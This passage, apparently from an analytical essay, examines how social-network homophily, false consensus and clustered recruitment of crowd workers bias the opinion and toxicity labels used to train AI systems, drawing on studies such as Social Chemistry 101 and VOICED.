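| In the country | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In the voter's circle | 72% | 42% | 63% | 56% |
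| After setting aside similar people | 69% | 47% | 59% | 62% |
| Estimate given | 62% | 42% | 53% | 56% |

When homophily is strong, red voters give higher estimates of red's support than blue voters do, which is false consensus. Blue voters give the higher estimates when homophily is weak, with an index of 0.08, which is false uniqueness. People go through the same mental steps in both cases, but weak homophily leaves little bias to remove, so setting aside similar people overcorrects.

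The index for opinions in the two-group example is also 0.08. If the same two parameters applied, objectors there would estimate on average that 40% of people object, and everyone else would estimate 42%. The false consensus of 8 points would become a slight false uniqueness, and both groups' estimates would be too low. The direction of the error therefore depends on how strongly people sort themselves by the opinion, which a developer is unlikely to know for a given comment.

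The researchers tested this prediction by asking 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten characteristics. Six characteristics showed false consensus in the United States, but only two did in Germany. The rest showed false uniqueness. Characteristics with higher homophily tended to show more false consensus, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.61 in the two countries. With only ten characteristics per country, neither correlation would be statistically significant on its own, but finding a positive correlation in both countries makes the pattern somewhat more credible.

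### Whether people know their own circles

The social sampling model assumes that people know their own circles well but make mistakes when they generalize from them to the wider public. The main evidence comes from a Dutch survey described in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2012). Its sample was much better than the usual group of students or online workers because it came from a panel that Statistics Netherlands had drawn at random from the population register. In the first round, 1,646 people took part.

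They reported their own position on ten characteristics, including income, education, health problems and number of friends. They then estimated what percentage of Dutch adults fell into each of the seven levels of each characteristic. Three months later, 1,416 people completed a second round, which asked for the same percentages among their social contacts, defined as adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

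As in the two-group example, if people describe their circles accurately, the average of a representative sample's descriptions should come close to the true national distribution, even though each circle is one-sided. The results fit this prediction. For a typical characteristic, the averaged circle reports correlated at 0.87 with the true distribution, while the averaged estimates of the Dutch population correlated at only 0.57. The circle reports had the smaller error for all ten characteristics. For conflicts with a partner, the typical error was 3 percentage points for the circle reports and 13 for the population estimates. For household income, the errors were nearly equal, at 4.9 and 5.5 points.

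This is good evidence that the circle reports were not skewed in one direction overall, but weaker evidence that people know their friends' views, because people who project their own answers onto their circles can produce the same average. Suppose every objector in the two-group example said that all their friends objected, and everyone else said that none of theirs did. The reports would still average 46%, even though they would be nearly worthless as descriptions of anyone's friends.

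Other results give the model some further support. Dutch participants whose reported circles were more like the national population estimated that population more accurately, but the correlation was a modest 0.30. In a separate study, 152 people described their circles twice, a week apart. Their answers were similar, with correlations from 0.68 for income to 0.92 for education, although they could have made the same mistakes both times.

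In *Socializing social sampling models* (2023), Giese and Hoffmann compared students' beliefs about their acquaintances with what those acquaintances reported about themselves. They invited all 112 first-year psychology students at the University of Konstanz to take part, and 104 completed both rounds, in November and the following May. Students reported seven things about themselves, such as how much they drank, studied and earned, and estimated the same things for their whole year group and for their acquaintances in it. They also marked whom they knew on a list of names and photographs, so the researchers could tell whose reports to compare with each student's estimates.

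The students misjudged both the whole year and their own acquaintances. In November, acquaintances reported an average of 5.6 drinks a week, but students estimated 7.5. Across the seven behaviours, students' beliefs about their acquaintances typically correlated at 0.13 with the acquaintances' reports and at 0.33 with the students' own behaviour. Allowing for real similarity between acquaintances barely reduced the second correlation, to 0.32. This suggests that students partly projected their own habits onto people they knew.

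Their estimates also responded little to changes in actual study time. In November, students reported studying an average of 10.7 hours a week outside the university, and by May this had dropped to 6.2. Their average estimate for their year group was 7.9 hours both times, which was too low in November and too high in May.

Giese and Hoffmann then fitted several versions of the social sampling model to each student's estimates. Versions in which students based their estimates mainly on friends and acquaintances fitted no better than versions in which they based them on everyone in their year. But the best version still included the two mental steps, with students setting aside people like themselves and failing to recall some of the rest.

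These results are evidence against the idea that people judge public opinion from an accurate picture of their friends, but they may understate how much people know about their friends. Each student knew about a third of the year group, so students' circles overlapped heavily and their averages cannot have differed much. That alone would lower the correlation with what acquaintances reported. The study also left out friends outside the course, and some of what it asked about, such as income, is hard to observe. People probably see more of how their friends react to an insult or a joke. These studies did not measure such reactions, so it remains unclear how well raters know what their own circles find offensive.

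A rater whose circle is one-sided and a rater who imagines that her friends agree with her will make the same kind of error in their labels. The remedies differ, though, because a more mixed circle will help a rater see more of the public only if she notices how its members differ from her.

### Knowing that friends are unrepresentative

One objection is that most adults know their friends are not a random sample of the country and can allow for this. The Dutch survey supports this. On average, participants estimated that their own category was less common in the country than in their circle, and that distant categories were more common. People on low incomes, for instance, would say that low incomes were less common in the country than among their friends. Participants also correctly described the country as more varied than their own circle.

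Raters can allow for the bias in their circles without removing it. An earlier version of the model, which Galesic and colleagues used in 2012, describes the adjustment as a move towards an even split between the possible answers. In their main analysis, people moved halfway. With two possible answers, an even split is 50%, so a rater in A would go from 38% to 44%, and a rater in B from 58% to 54%. Both end up closer to the true 46% because the public is nearly evenly divided. The same adjustment hurts when the public is nearly unanimous. If only 10% of people object to a comment, and a rater's circle shows this correctly, the adjustment moves the rater's estimate from 10% to 30%.

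Such a shift also doesn't prove that people are correcting deliberately. Galesic and colleagues point out that memory errors would also pull estimates towards the middle. Starting from an even split and updating it too little would have the same effect.

A rater who corrects her estimate in a principled way may also have too little information about the other group. Suppose a rater in A knows that the country is 60% A and 40% B, and that 30% of A objects. To estimate how much of the country objects, she still needs to know how much of B does, but only two of her ten contacts are in B.

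- If neither objects, she estimates 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 0% = 18%.
- If one objects, she estimates 38%.
- If both object, she estimates 58%.

Because 70% of B objects, there is a 49% chance that both do. So nearly half of such careful raters would wrongly answer that most people object. Knowing that their circle is one-sided does not give raters information about the people missing from it.

Information from outside the circle can correct this picture. People also learn about the public from news, polls and education, which Lee and Karimi acknowledge their model leaves out. In the Dutch survey, well-educated participants had a fairly good idea of how education was distributed in the country. Outside information is more likely to help people estimate education levels or voting than reactions to a particular comment, which pollsters rarely ask about.

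### When some people have many more contacts

The reports in the two-group example averaged out to the truth because everyone had ten contacts. Real people differ widely in how many contacts they have. Someone with a hundred contacts appears in a hundred circles and someone with five appears in five, so well-connected people have more influence on what others see.

The friendship paradox is that, on average, people have fewer friends than their friends do. Suppose one person is friends with three others, who do not know each other. The average number of friends in this group of four is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, but three of the four have only one friend, and that friend has three.

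The same thing happens with opinions if the people who hold them are better connected. Suppose there is no homophily at all, but objectors have 20 contacts each and everyone else has ten. Objectors then make up

(0.46 × 20) / (0.46 × 20 + 0.54 × 10) = 63%

of all contacts. The typical rater in either group sees a clear majority objecting when only 46% of the public does. The difference need not be this large. If objectors have just 18% more contacts than other people, they already make up slightly more than half of everyone's contacts.

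Homophily pushes groups A and B in opposite directions here, so their errors cancel in a balanced sample. Unequal contacts can push everyone in the same direction, and averaging then leaves the error in place. The result can resemble pluralistic ignorance, with raters from both groups agreeing on the same wrong answer.

The number of contacts may vary with group size. In the American schools, students in very small racial groups averaged fewer than six friends, while students in groups that made up most of a school averaged more than eight. If people in A had eight contacts, people in B had six, and everyone mixed at random, the average circle would have 43% objecting instead of 46%. This difference between groups causes only a small error. A difference in the number of contacts between people who object and people who don't would matter more, but the school data don't include opinions.

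In *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016) explored how bad the distortion can get. In what they call the majority illusion, a trait is rare overall but most of a person's contacts have it. In their first example, three people in a network of 14 have the trait. If those three are the best-connected people, at least half of every other person's contacts have it. If they are three less connected people, this is true for none of the other 11.

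The simulated networks had 10,000 people, 5% of whom had the trait. In the most unequal networks, where a few people had very many contacts, between 60% and 80% of people saw the trait in more than half of their contacts. The illusion was stronger when well-connected people were more likely to have the trait and when they were linked mainly to people with few contacts. It was much weaker in networks where people had similar numbers of contacts.

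Lerman and colleagues also produced the illusion in real networks, including links between political blogs, mutual followers on Twitter and emails at the energy company Enron. When 20% of members had the trait, as many as 60% to 70% of all members could see it in most of their contacts. But the researchers chose who had the trait, and reassigned it to better-connected members until the illusion appeared. Their results show that a large illusion is possible in real networks, but not that any actual opinion is distributed that way. A developer would need to know whether people who find a comment offensive have more contacts, or post more, than people who don't.

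Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi (2025), in *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, proved that no network structure can guarantee that most people see the correct majority around them. Even when everyone has the same number of contacts, more than half of people in some networks can see the wrong majority. Their reports can still average out as in the two-group example. If two thirds of people saw 55% of their contacts objecting and the remaining third saw 28%, the reports would average 46%, but two thirds of people would answer yes to "Would most people object?"

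## When the rater pool is itself a network

Developers rarely hire raters at random from the target population. They usually take whoever a contractor, a website or a university department has signed up. Such a pool may contain too many people from one group. Even if the pool is balanced, its members may have one-sided social circles. Some may also know one another, because a friend told them about the job or they work in the same office.

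Each of these problems can occur without the others. Raters chosen at random from a population register would be representative of the country but still mostly know people like themselves. A hundred strangers who never talk to each other could all come from group B.

### Who is in the pool and whom they know

In the two-group example, a developer might hire a representative pool, with 60% of raters from group A and 40% from B, or a skewed one, with 20% from A and 80% from B. The raters' circles might be homophilous, so that raters in A see 38% of their contacts object to the comment and raters in B see 58%. Or their circles might be as mixed as the population, so that every rater sees 46% object. The table assumes that raters believe the public resembles their own circle.

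| Pool | Circles | Raters who object | Average estimate of how many people object | Raters who say most people would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Mixed | 46% | 46% | 0% |
| Representative | Homophilous | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| Skewed | Mixed | 62% | 46% | 0% |
| Skewed | Homophilous | 62% | 54% | 80% |

When a developer asks an own-view question, the share of raters who object depends only on who is in the pool. The developer can therefore concentrate on recruitment and mostly ignore whom the raters know, unless friends have changed what the raters find offensive.

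Answers to the consensus question depend mainly on how mixed the raters' social circles are. If the circles are mixed, every rater answers correctly, even in a badly skewed pool. If they are homophilous, 40% of a perfectly representative pool gets it wrong, as does 80% of the skewed pool, where the wrong answer wins the vote. Weighting could bring the 62% back to 46%, but it could only reduce the share of wrong answers from 80% to 40%.

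Real answers would vary within each group, because raters in the same group have different contacts. If each rater had ten contacts, about 26% of those with mixed circles would know six or more objectors and would wrongly answer yes. In the skewed pool with homophilous circles, the share answering yes would fall from 80% to about 50%. The cases would differ less, and a developer would find it harder to tell from the labels which case applied.

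### Who knew whom on Mechanical Turk

Crowdsourcing sites show employers almost nothing about the people doing the work. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) used surveys of workers on four platforms and 118 interviews in India to challenge many researchers' assumption that these people worked alone. Roughly a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed, in both India and the United States, had come to the site through a friend.

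The researchers also paid 4,856 workers 25 cents each to mark their location on a map, then asked how they had found the task. Of these workers, 41.3% had found it through online forums and 36.0% by searching the site. Workers arrived in bursts, and on days when more than 100 people did the task, 55.4% came from forums, compared with 21.8% on quieter days. The task paid unusually well for a minute's work, so these percentages may not be typical. But they suggest that a job that fills within hours draws heavily on people who read the same few forums.

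Some workers shared the labeling itself. One married couple passed tasks to each other: the wife took those that depended on language, and the husband took those that depended on design. Another woman, who rated search results on UHRS, Microsoft's in-house platform, had her sons help her sort search terms and "adult content". In such cases, a label that appears to come from one rater may reflect the judgement of others in the household.

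Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, measured how common such ties were. In August and September 2015, they paid 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to take part. They estimated that this was nearly everyone active on the site. Each worker made up a nickname, exchanged nicknames with any other workers they knew, and entered the ones they received. Barring a lucky guess, a tie could therefore appear only if two workers had been in touch.

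Only 1,389 workers, or 13.4%, had a tie to anyone else. They had 5,268 ties among them. The median connected worker had two ties, and one had 321. Nearly 90% of ties were between people who communicated on forums.

On this evidence, most workers had no ties to other workers. There were probably more ties than this, since some workers who knew each other will not have bothered to swap nicknames. More than half of the unconnected workers used forums, where they could follow the same job tips without knowing anyone.

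Connected workers tended to know people in their own country. Americans made up 85.7% of connected workers, but 94.3% of their ties were to other Americans. Indians made up 13.0%, but 58.0% of their ties were to other Indians. These figures give Coleman indices of about 0.60 and 0.52, higher than those of most racial groups in the American schools. Workers also tended to know people who used the same forums, did the same types of task and had been on the site for a similar time.

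Yin and colleagues found no consistent homophily by age, gender or education, which is reassuring if the worry is shared opinions. But they did not ask about politics, religion or race, so we can't tell from their map whether connected workers found the same things offensive. Many of the ties were also weak. Among American pairs, 83.2% discussed tasks and only 12.5% discussed daily life. Swapping job links with a stranger on a forum doesn't really give a worker a friend whose reactions might shape her sense of what the public thinks. Pairs outside the United States talked about daily life more often (30.2%) and relied more on private channels, so more of them may have been friends.

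Screening for quality can raise the share of connected workers. Amazon gives some workers "Masters" status, which employers treat as a mark of good work. Among connected workers, 11.4% had this status, compared with 6.9% of the rest. If an employer had admitted only Masters, about 20% of workers would have been connected, compared with 13.4% of the full pool.

Yin and colleagues warned employers that the workers they recruit "are not an independent sample". Their map shows that a crowd can be a network, but it is eleven years old and covers a single site, so it is only weak evidence about the pools developers use today.

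### How developers fill pools now

In 2022, Anthropic collected an influential set of chatbot preferences through Mechanical Turk. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, the company mainly hired American workers with Masters status and kept the most prolific, then added others from the freelance site Upwork. About 68% of these raters were White, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. For its later Claude 3 and Claude 4 models, Anthropic mentions only "several data work platforms" that hire and manage the raters. Outsiders can learn how such platforms find people only from workers' accounts, journalism and a few surveys.

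Much of the recruitment is public. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) counted more than 5,770 advertisements in 62 countries over four months from one company, Mindrift. But Mindrift also pays its raters for recommending people who go on to complete work. The company says recommendations do not affect whom it selects.

Mindrift's raters gather on a chat server, which reached 10,000 members in July 2025. One announcement there invited people to claim a place on a project by posting an elephant emoji, and a South African rater said that anyone too slow missed out. So even if a company recruits from dozens of countries, the raters on a given project may be whoever was watching the same channel when the project was announced.

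Other firms bring raters together through training. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has trained recruits for several of Mindrift's competitors, told Pulitzer Center that more than 100 trainers in Kenya each had to train 100 people a week, and that perhaps ten of each hundred stayed. The contractor Sama also runs a course in Kenya, and J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* describes how graduates then seek jobs at Sama and its partner firms. Raters taught by the same trainer may interpret a vague word such as "toxic" the same way, even if they have no friends in common.

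Some raters work in the same building. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) surveyed data workers and content moderators, nearly all of them in Kenya. Of the 67 who described their workplace, 37 had worked only on site and 27 partly on site. A union circulated the questionnaire, and most respondents had worked for Sama, so these proportions can't be generalized to the whole industry.

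Informal recruitment also continues. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports that Chinese companies recruit Kenyans, often students, through WhatsApp and organise the work in groups there. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes middlemen who look for recruits in Nairobi's slums.

Most of this Kenyan evidence concerns data work in general. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 33 of 134 Kenyan data workers said they had verified users' preferences, while 120 had done some form of data labeling. Workers may be recruited differently for preference work than for other labeling tasks, such as drawing boxes around cars.

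The best evidence against the idea that raters join through friends comes from *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux et al., 2025), which found that most of the workers surveyed had discovered the platforms through an internet search. The pool still skewed male and young. Of about 635 workers who gave their gender and age, 76% were men and 74% were between 18 and 34. Workers can also form ties after they join. One Egyptian worker had started a Facebook group for fellow UHRS raters and was running about 20 groups in all.

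Better-paid work draws on different people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist who found the data company Mercor through a LinkedIn advertisement. Her first project put her in a Slack channel with several hundred others, who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Such a group may include few people who left school at 16, even if its members are scattered across a country.

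Academic datasets often draw their raters from much narrower sources. All the raters for *SocialPersona* (2026), a test of how well AI systems infer people's interests from social media, were students at the researchers' institution. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026) describes finding eight raters through trusted professional contacts and freelance sites for a Russian dataset on signs of suicidal thinking.

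How much a narrow source of raters matters depends on what they are asked. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of chatbot preferences whose raters all came through one labeling company and were told to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Their social circles should have little effect on such answers, but the results depend heavily on whom the company recruited.

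A large chat group could even give raters a more accurate idea of public opinion, since a server with members in dozens of countries is more varied than most people's friends. But members would have to talk about what offends them, and people on worker forums have mostly talked about finding work.

### What correlated raters are worth

Raters from the same source may give similar answers because they share a background, a trainer or a set of friends. Survey statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much this similarity reduces the information in the data.

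Call the raters from one source a cluster, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the answers that two raters in the same cluster give to the same comment. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any two raters, and 1 if they always give the same answer. If n raters come in clusters of m, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent raters. The part below the line is the design effect. It starts at 1, for the rater's own random variation, and adds ρ for each of the m − 1 other people in the cluster whose answers vary along with hers. The formula assumes that clusters are the same size and unrelated to one another.

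With 100 raters in five clusters of 20 and a within-cluster correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the raters are equivalent to about 34 independent ones. If close to half of them object to a comment, the standard error of that share is about 8.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 independent raters. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice between any two people, but it increases the standard error much more when clusters are large.

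| How 100 raters were found | Independent raters they are worth, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Each one separately | 100 |
| 20 clusters of 5 | 71 |
| 5 clusters of 20 | 34 |
| 1 cluster of 100 | 9 |

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Yin and colleagues recorded who knew whom but not how they labeled anything, so their data can't supply a real one. The two-group example gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose that each cluster comes entirely from A or entirely from B, with a 60% chance of A. For the own-view question, ρ is then the variation between the groups divided by the total variation:

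(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4²) / (0.46 × 0.54) = 0.0384 / 0.2484 = 0.15.

The 0.4² comes from the 40-point gap between the groups' rates of objection. A hundred raters in five such clusters provide about as much information as 25 independent raters, even if none of them have ever spoken to each other.

The same recruitment does more harm to the consensus question. If every rater in A sees 38% and answers no, and every rater in B sees 58% and answers yes, everyone in a cluster gives the same answer, so ρ is 1. The 100 raters are then worth only five independent ones, one for each cluster. If each rater has ten contacts, raters in the same cluster would sometimes give different answers by chance. That lowers ρ to about 0.25, and the 100 raters are worth 17 or 18. Raters with friends in common would see some of the same reactions, which would raise ρ again.

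*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers did not select raters for agreement in 2022. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. A crowd is wise in this sense only if its members' errors tend to cancel out. Not selecting for agreement helps because it keeps raters with unusual views, but it can't make raters independent if they came from the same source.

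Training can also raise ρ. On the Russian project, a machine-learning specialist reviewed 30 of each rater's first 500 labels and gave feedback. Developers want this when raters are applying a rule, since they should all read it the same way. But if raters are asked for their own reactions, similar feedback could lead several of them to repeat the specialist's opinion.

In the most extreme case, two raters are the same person. Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026), in *Social Signal Bench*, collected judgements of signals such as hesitation from interns trained for the task. In early rounds, one intern could label both the audio and the video version of a recording, and the scoring treated the two sets of labels as coming from independent raters. Their formula gives a signal a weight of 0.66 when one rater marks it with medium confidence and 0.88 when two do, so a single intern could raise the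 weight to 0.88 by marking the same signal in both versions. Ravi and colleagues report the problem themselves and limited each rater to one version in later rounds.

### Why more raters from one source don't help

Adding raters reduces noise, which varies from one draw of raters to the next, but not bias, which is the same in every draw. In the skewed pool, the standard error falls from about 5 points with 100 independent raters to half a point with 10,000. The larger sample therefore gives an estimate very close to 62%, when the right answer is 46%.

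If the developer labels a comment toxic when at least half the raters object, adding raters from the skewed pool makes this comment more likely to be mislabeled. Ten raters wrongly label it toxic 87% of the time, and a hundred do so more than 99% of the time.

Differences between sources can cause both correlation and bias. If a developer picks many sources at random, their peculiarities partly cancel, and the design effect describes how much precision is lost. A developer who uses only one source gets its peculiarities in every label, and comparing raters with one another won't reveal them because everyone in the pool shares them.

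The number of sources also limits how much noise a developer can remove. With five clusters and a ρ of 0.1, the raters are equivalent to at most 5 / 0.1 = 50 independent raters, however many are hired. A developer with 20 people in each cluster already has the equivalent of about 34, and hiring another 20,000 from the same five sources would still not bring the total to 50.

A new source can help much more if it leans the other way. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of raters from a source that is 90% A. On average 34% of them object, so the share of all raters who object falls from 62% to 48%, close to the true 46%. With homophilous circles, only 10% of the new raters say that most people would object. This lowers the share of all raters who say so from 80% to 45%, and the vote now gives the right answer.

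Changing suppliers does not necessarily bring in new raters, however. Workers can reach UHRS through Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, according to Raymond and colleagues, so a team that switches between those three may get the same people. Joan Kinyua, who heads an association of Kenyan data labelers, told Pulitzer Center that she had worked for more than 20 such companies since 2017.

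## Judging norms and toxicity on behalf of others

Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday norms, includes raters' estimates of agreement but no actual figures to compare them with. In another dataset, which covers political comments, raters predicted the reactions of people who also gave their own ratings, so anyone can check the predictions.

### How many people would agree?

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The researchers took 104,000 short descriptions of situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of very short stories. They paid crowd workers to write the rules each situation brought to mind. Workers then answered questions about each rule, including a consensus question with five possible answers about what portion of people "probably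 agree" with it.

| Answer | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Almost no one | Murdering people is great |
| About 5–25% | People occasionally think this | Ghosts exist |
| About 50% | Controversial | It's okay to have an abortion |
| About 75–90% | Common belief | It's okay to try again when you fail |
| Above 90% | Universally true | It's bad to deliberately hurt your pets |

The bands leave gaps, so a worker who thinks that 35% of people agree has to round up or down. Rounding can hide moderate errors in judging consensus. In the two-group example, 46% of people object to the comment, and raters with homophilous circles see either 38% or 58% of their contacts object. All three figures are closest to the 50% band, so every rater would give the right answer. Larger errors would still change the answer. Raters who knew only their own group would see 30% or 70% object, and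 would choose "people occasionally think this" or "common belief". The bands also can't show whether a narrow majority agrees or disagrees.

The question is ambiguous about which people it covers. Forbes and colleagues wanted to capture the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, and they note that some norms, such as greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, vary widely between cultures. Yet *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023), which reuses the data, includes instructions telling a language model that the workers had estimated agreement among "the world population". A worker's estimate could be accurate for Americans but badly wrong for the world population.

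The 137 workers were 89% White and 55% women, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Before joining, they had to pass a quiz on the guidelines and a manual review of rules they had written. They were probably careful, but this screening did not test whether they knew what the public thinks. They answered the questions 365,000 times, an average of about 2,700 each, so one worker's beliefs about public opinion could affect thousands of labels.

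Forbes and colleagues explain that workers could also "mark their disagreement" with a rule through the consensus question, which asked how many people agree with it. Elsewhere on the form, workers had to record the judgement expressed in the rule, such as that an action is bad, even if they thought otherwise. A worker who thinks a rule is popular but wrong therefore has no clear answer to the consensus question. If she picks a low band to register her own objection, she is reporting her own view instead of estimating other people's, and the label won't show this.

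Another question came close to asking about social circles. Forbes and colleagues asked workers how much cultural pressure "you (or those you know) feel" about an action, but not who those people were or how they differed from the rest of the country.

For 400 of the rules, 50 workers each gave an estimate, which made it possible to compare groups. Women, people in more urban areas and people in states that vote Democratic gave slightly higher estimates than other workers for the same rules. If all the workers had the same population in mind, these groups cannot all have been right on average. The form did not directly ask workers whether they agreed with a rule, so we can't tell whether false consensus caused the differences.

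### Guesses reused as measurements

Forbes and colleagues sometimes treat the estimates as facts about the public. One of their charts multiplies each rule's moral judgement, from −2 to 2, by its estimated agreement, from 0 to 4. They describe the result as running from "universally-agreed bad actions" to universally agreed good ones, although they note in a footnote that the chart is only illustrative. They also trained a language model to write rules and estimate agreement with them, then applied it to 50,000 news headlines. Headlines from right-leaning outlets got very slightly lower estimated agreement, a correlation of −0.015. Because the model was trained on workers' guesses, this correlation doesn't measure anyone's actual views.

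Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, used the estimates to measure how controversial each rule is. In their example, "It's okay to have abortion," one of five workers answered that people occasionally think this, one called it a common belief, and three called it controversial. Wan and colleagues score disagreement as the share of workers who did not choose the most common answer, which is two fifths here.

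But these workers disagreed about how many people accept abortion, not about abortion itself. If all five had called the rule controversial, the disagreement score would be zero. A rule that divides the public evenly would then look the same as one that nobody disputes. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers could hire just one or two raters for texts with low predicted disagreement, so the most divisive rules might get the fewest raters.

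Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, reused the 400 rules with 50 estimates each, which came from 100 workers living in the United States. They scored 11 language models by how far each model's answer was from the workers' most common answer, which they say reflects the workers' "collective judgment". That fairly describes what the workers believed, but a model that gave the true percentage would lose points wherever the workers had misjudged it.

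The researchers also measured how far the workers agreed with one another, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when everyone gives the same answer to each item and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. For the 100 workers, Galarnyk and colleagues report −0.032. At face value, this means the workers' answers to "It is good to be patient" were spread across the bands in much the same way as their answers to "It's okay to have sex on camera", which is hard to believe. The figure is also below the minimum that the usual formula allows with 50 answers per rule, which is about −1/49, or −0.02. Perhaps some answers were missing, or the software handled them in an unusual way.

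People probably agreed only modestly about how widely a rule is accepted. When Forbes and colleagues had people judge a random selection of rules that workers had already labeled, these judgments matched the recorded agreement band with a score of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for whether an action is something people control. This is a problem for the rest of the collection, because most of the 292,000 rules have an estimate from only one worker.

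Forbes and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Galarnyk and colleagues do not report checking the estimates against a representative survey. In the closest comparison, an experiment by Krueger and Clement, students misjudged national agreement with personality statements by about 22 points on average. An error of that size could easily move a rule into the next band. Some rules would be fairly easy to check because pollsters already ask about topics such as abortion, but few ask about everyday matters such as blenders.

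### Predicting what another party finds offensive

Raters differ in how toxic they themselves find a post, apart from any mistakes they make about other people's reactions. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 social media posts. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). People with more traditional values found posts with swearing somewhat more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and those with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive.

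Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked about both. Their dataset, VOICED, contains 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC: 600 contain the word "abortion", 600 contain the word "gun", and the other 1,110 are on any subject. The researchers ran nine automatic classifiers and chose a third of those 1,110 from comments that split the classifiers almost evenly, so the set is harder to judge than a random sample would be.

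Each rater was a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent (someone who identifies with neither party). Raters first said how offensive they found a comment, then how offensive they thought members of each of the other two groups would find it. Asking raters to predict how a named group other than their own would label an item is called vicarious annotation. It is narrower than asking about "most people" because the rater knows exactly whose reactions to predict.

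The researchers hired raters through Mechanical Turk and began with a pilot in which 117 people rated 270 comments. Of these people, 66% were Democrats, 23% were Republicans and 11% were Independents. If a developer had recruited raters this way without balancing them by party, three quarters of them could only have guessed what offends Republicans. For the final dataset, the researchers planned on 20 raters per comment and reserved at least six places for each group. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents.

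Weerasooriya and colleagues took each group's majority vote on each comment and compared the votes using Cohen's kappa. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. On the general comments, the groups' own reactions matched only moderately. Kappa was 0.43 between Democrats and Independents, 0.39 between Independents and Republicans, and 0.34 between Democrats and Republicans.

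People also often found comments offensive without wanting them removed. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to ban only 23% of the general comments that their own group found offensive, and Independents wanted to ban 17%. The own-view question would therefore be a poor substitute for asking what a site should allow.

The table shows how well each group predicted the others' reactions. For comparison, it also shows how well the predictors' own reactions matched those of the group they were judging, which is the result they would have got by assuming that the other group felt as they did.

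| Group judged | Judged by | General comments: prediction | General comments: own reaction | Abortion comments: prediction | Abortion comments: own reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
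| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

On the general comments, raters' predictions of another group's reactions were about as accurate as assuming that both groups react the same way. On the abortion comments, the predictions were less accurate than that assumption in all six cases. For example, Independents and Republicans reacted fairly similarly, but each group predicted the other's reactions poorly.

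For comments about guns, all the kappa values are between −0.05 and 0.10, including those for the groups' own reactions. The groups may still have seen these comments similarly. If two groups each call 90% of comments offensive, their labels would match on 82% of comments by chance alone, so an actual match of 82% would give a kappa of zero.

### Why agreement does not make a label right

The most important result in VOICED is that, on the general comments, Democrats' and Independents' predictions of what offends Republicans matched each other better than they matched Republicans' own answers. The two sets of predictions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.49, the closest agreement between any two groups, but with Republicans' answers at only 0.37 and 0.35. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that a moderation team of Democrats and Independents could be quite consistent about what offends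 Republicans without reflecting what actually does.

If each group labeled half of the comments offensive, these numbers would mean that Democrats and Independents make the same prediction for about 75 out of 100 comments. Democrats would match the Republicans' own majority vote on about 69, and Independents on about 68. The two groups would therefore both be right on about 55 comments and both be wrong on about 19, so about a quarter of the labels they agreed on would be wrong.

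If the two groups' errors had been unrelated, kappa between their predictions would have been about 0.13 (0.37 × 0.35). The observed kappa of 0.49 is much higher because the groups tended to get the same comments wrong. A developer who saw only these predictions could not tell the shared errors from correct answers.

Disagreement between raters can reveal some errors in consensus labels, but raters can also agree on a wrong label. The only way to confirm that the labels are correct is to compare them with the stated views of the people the raters are judging for.

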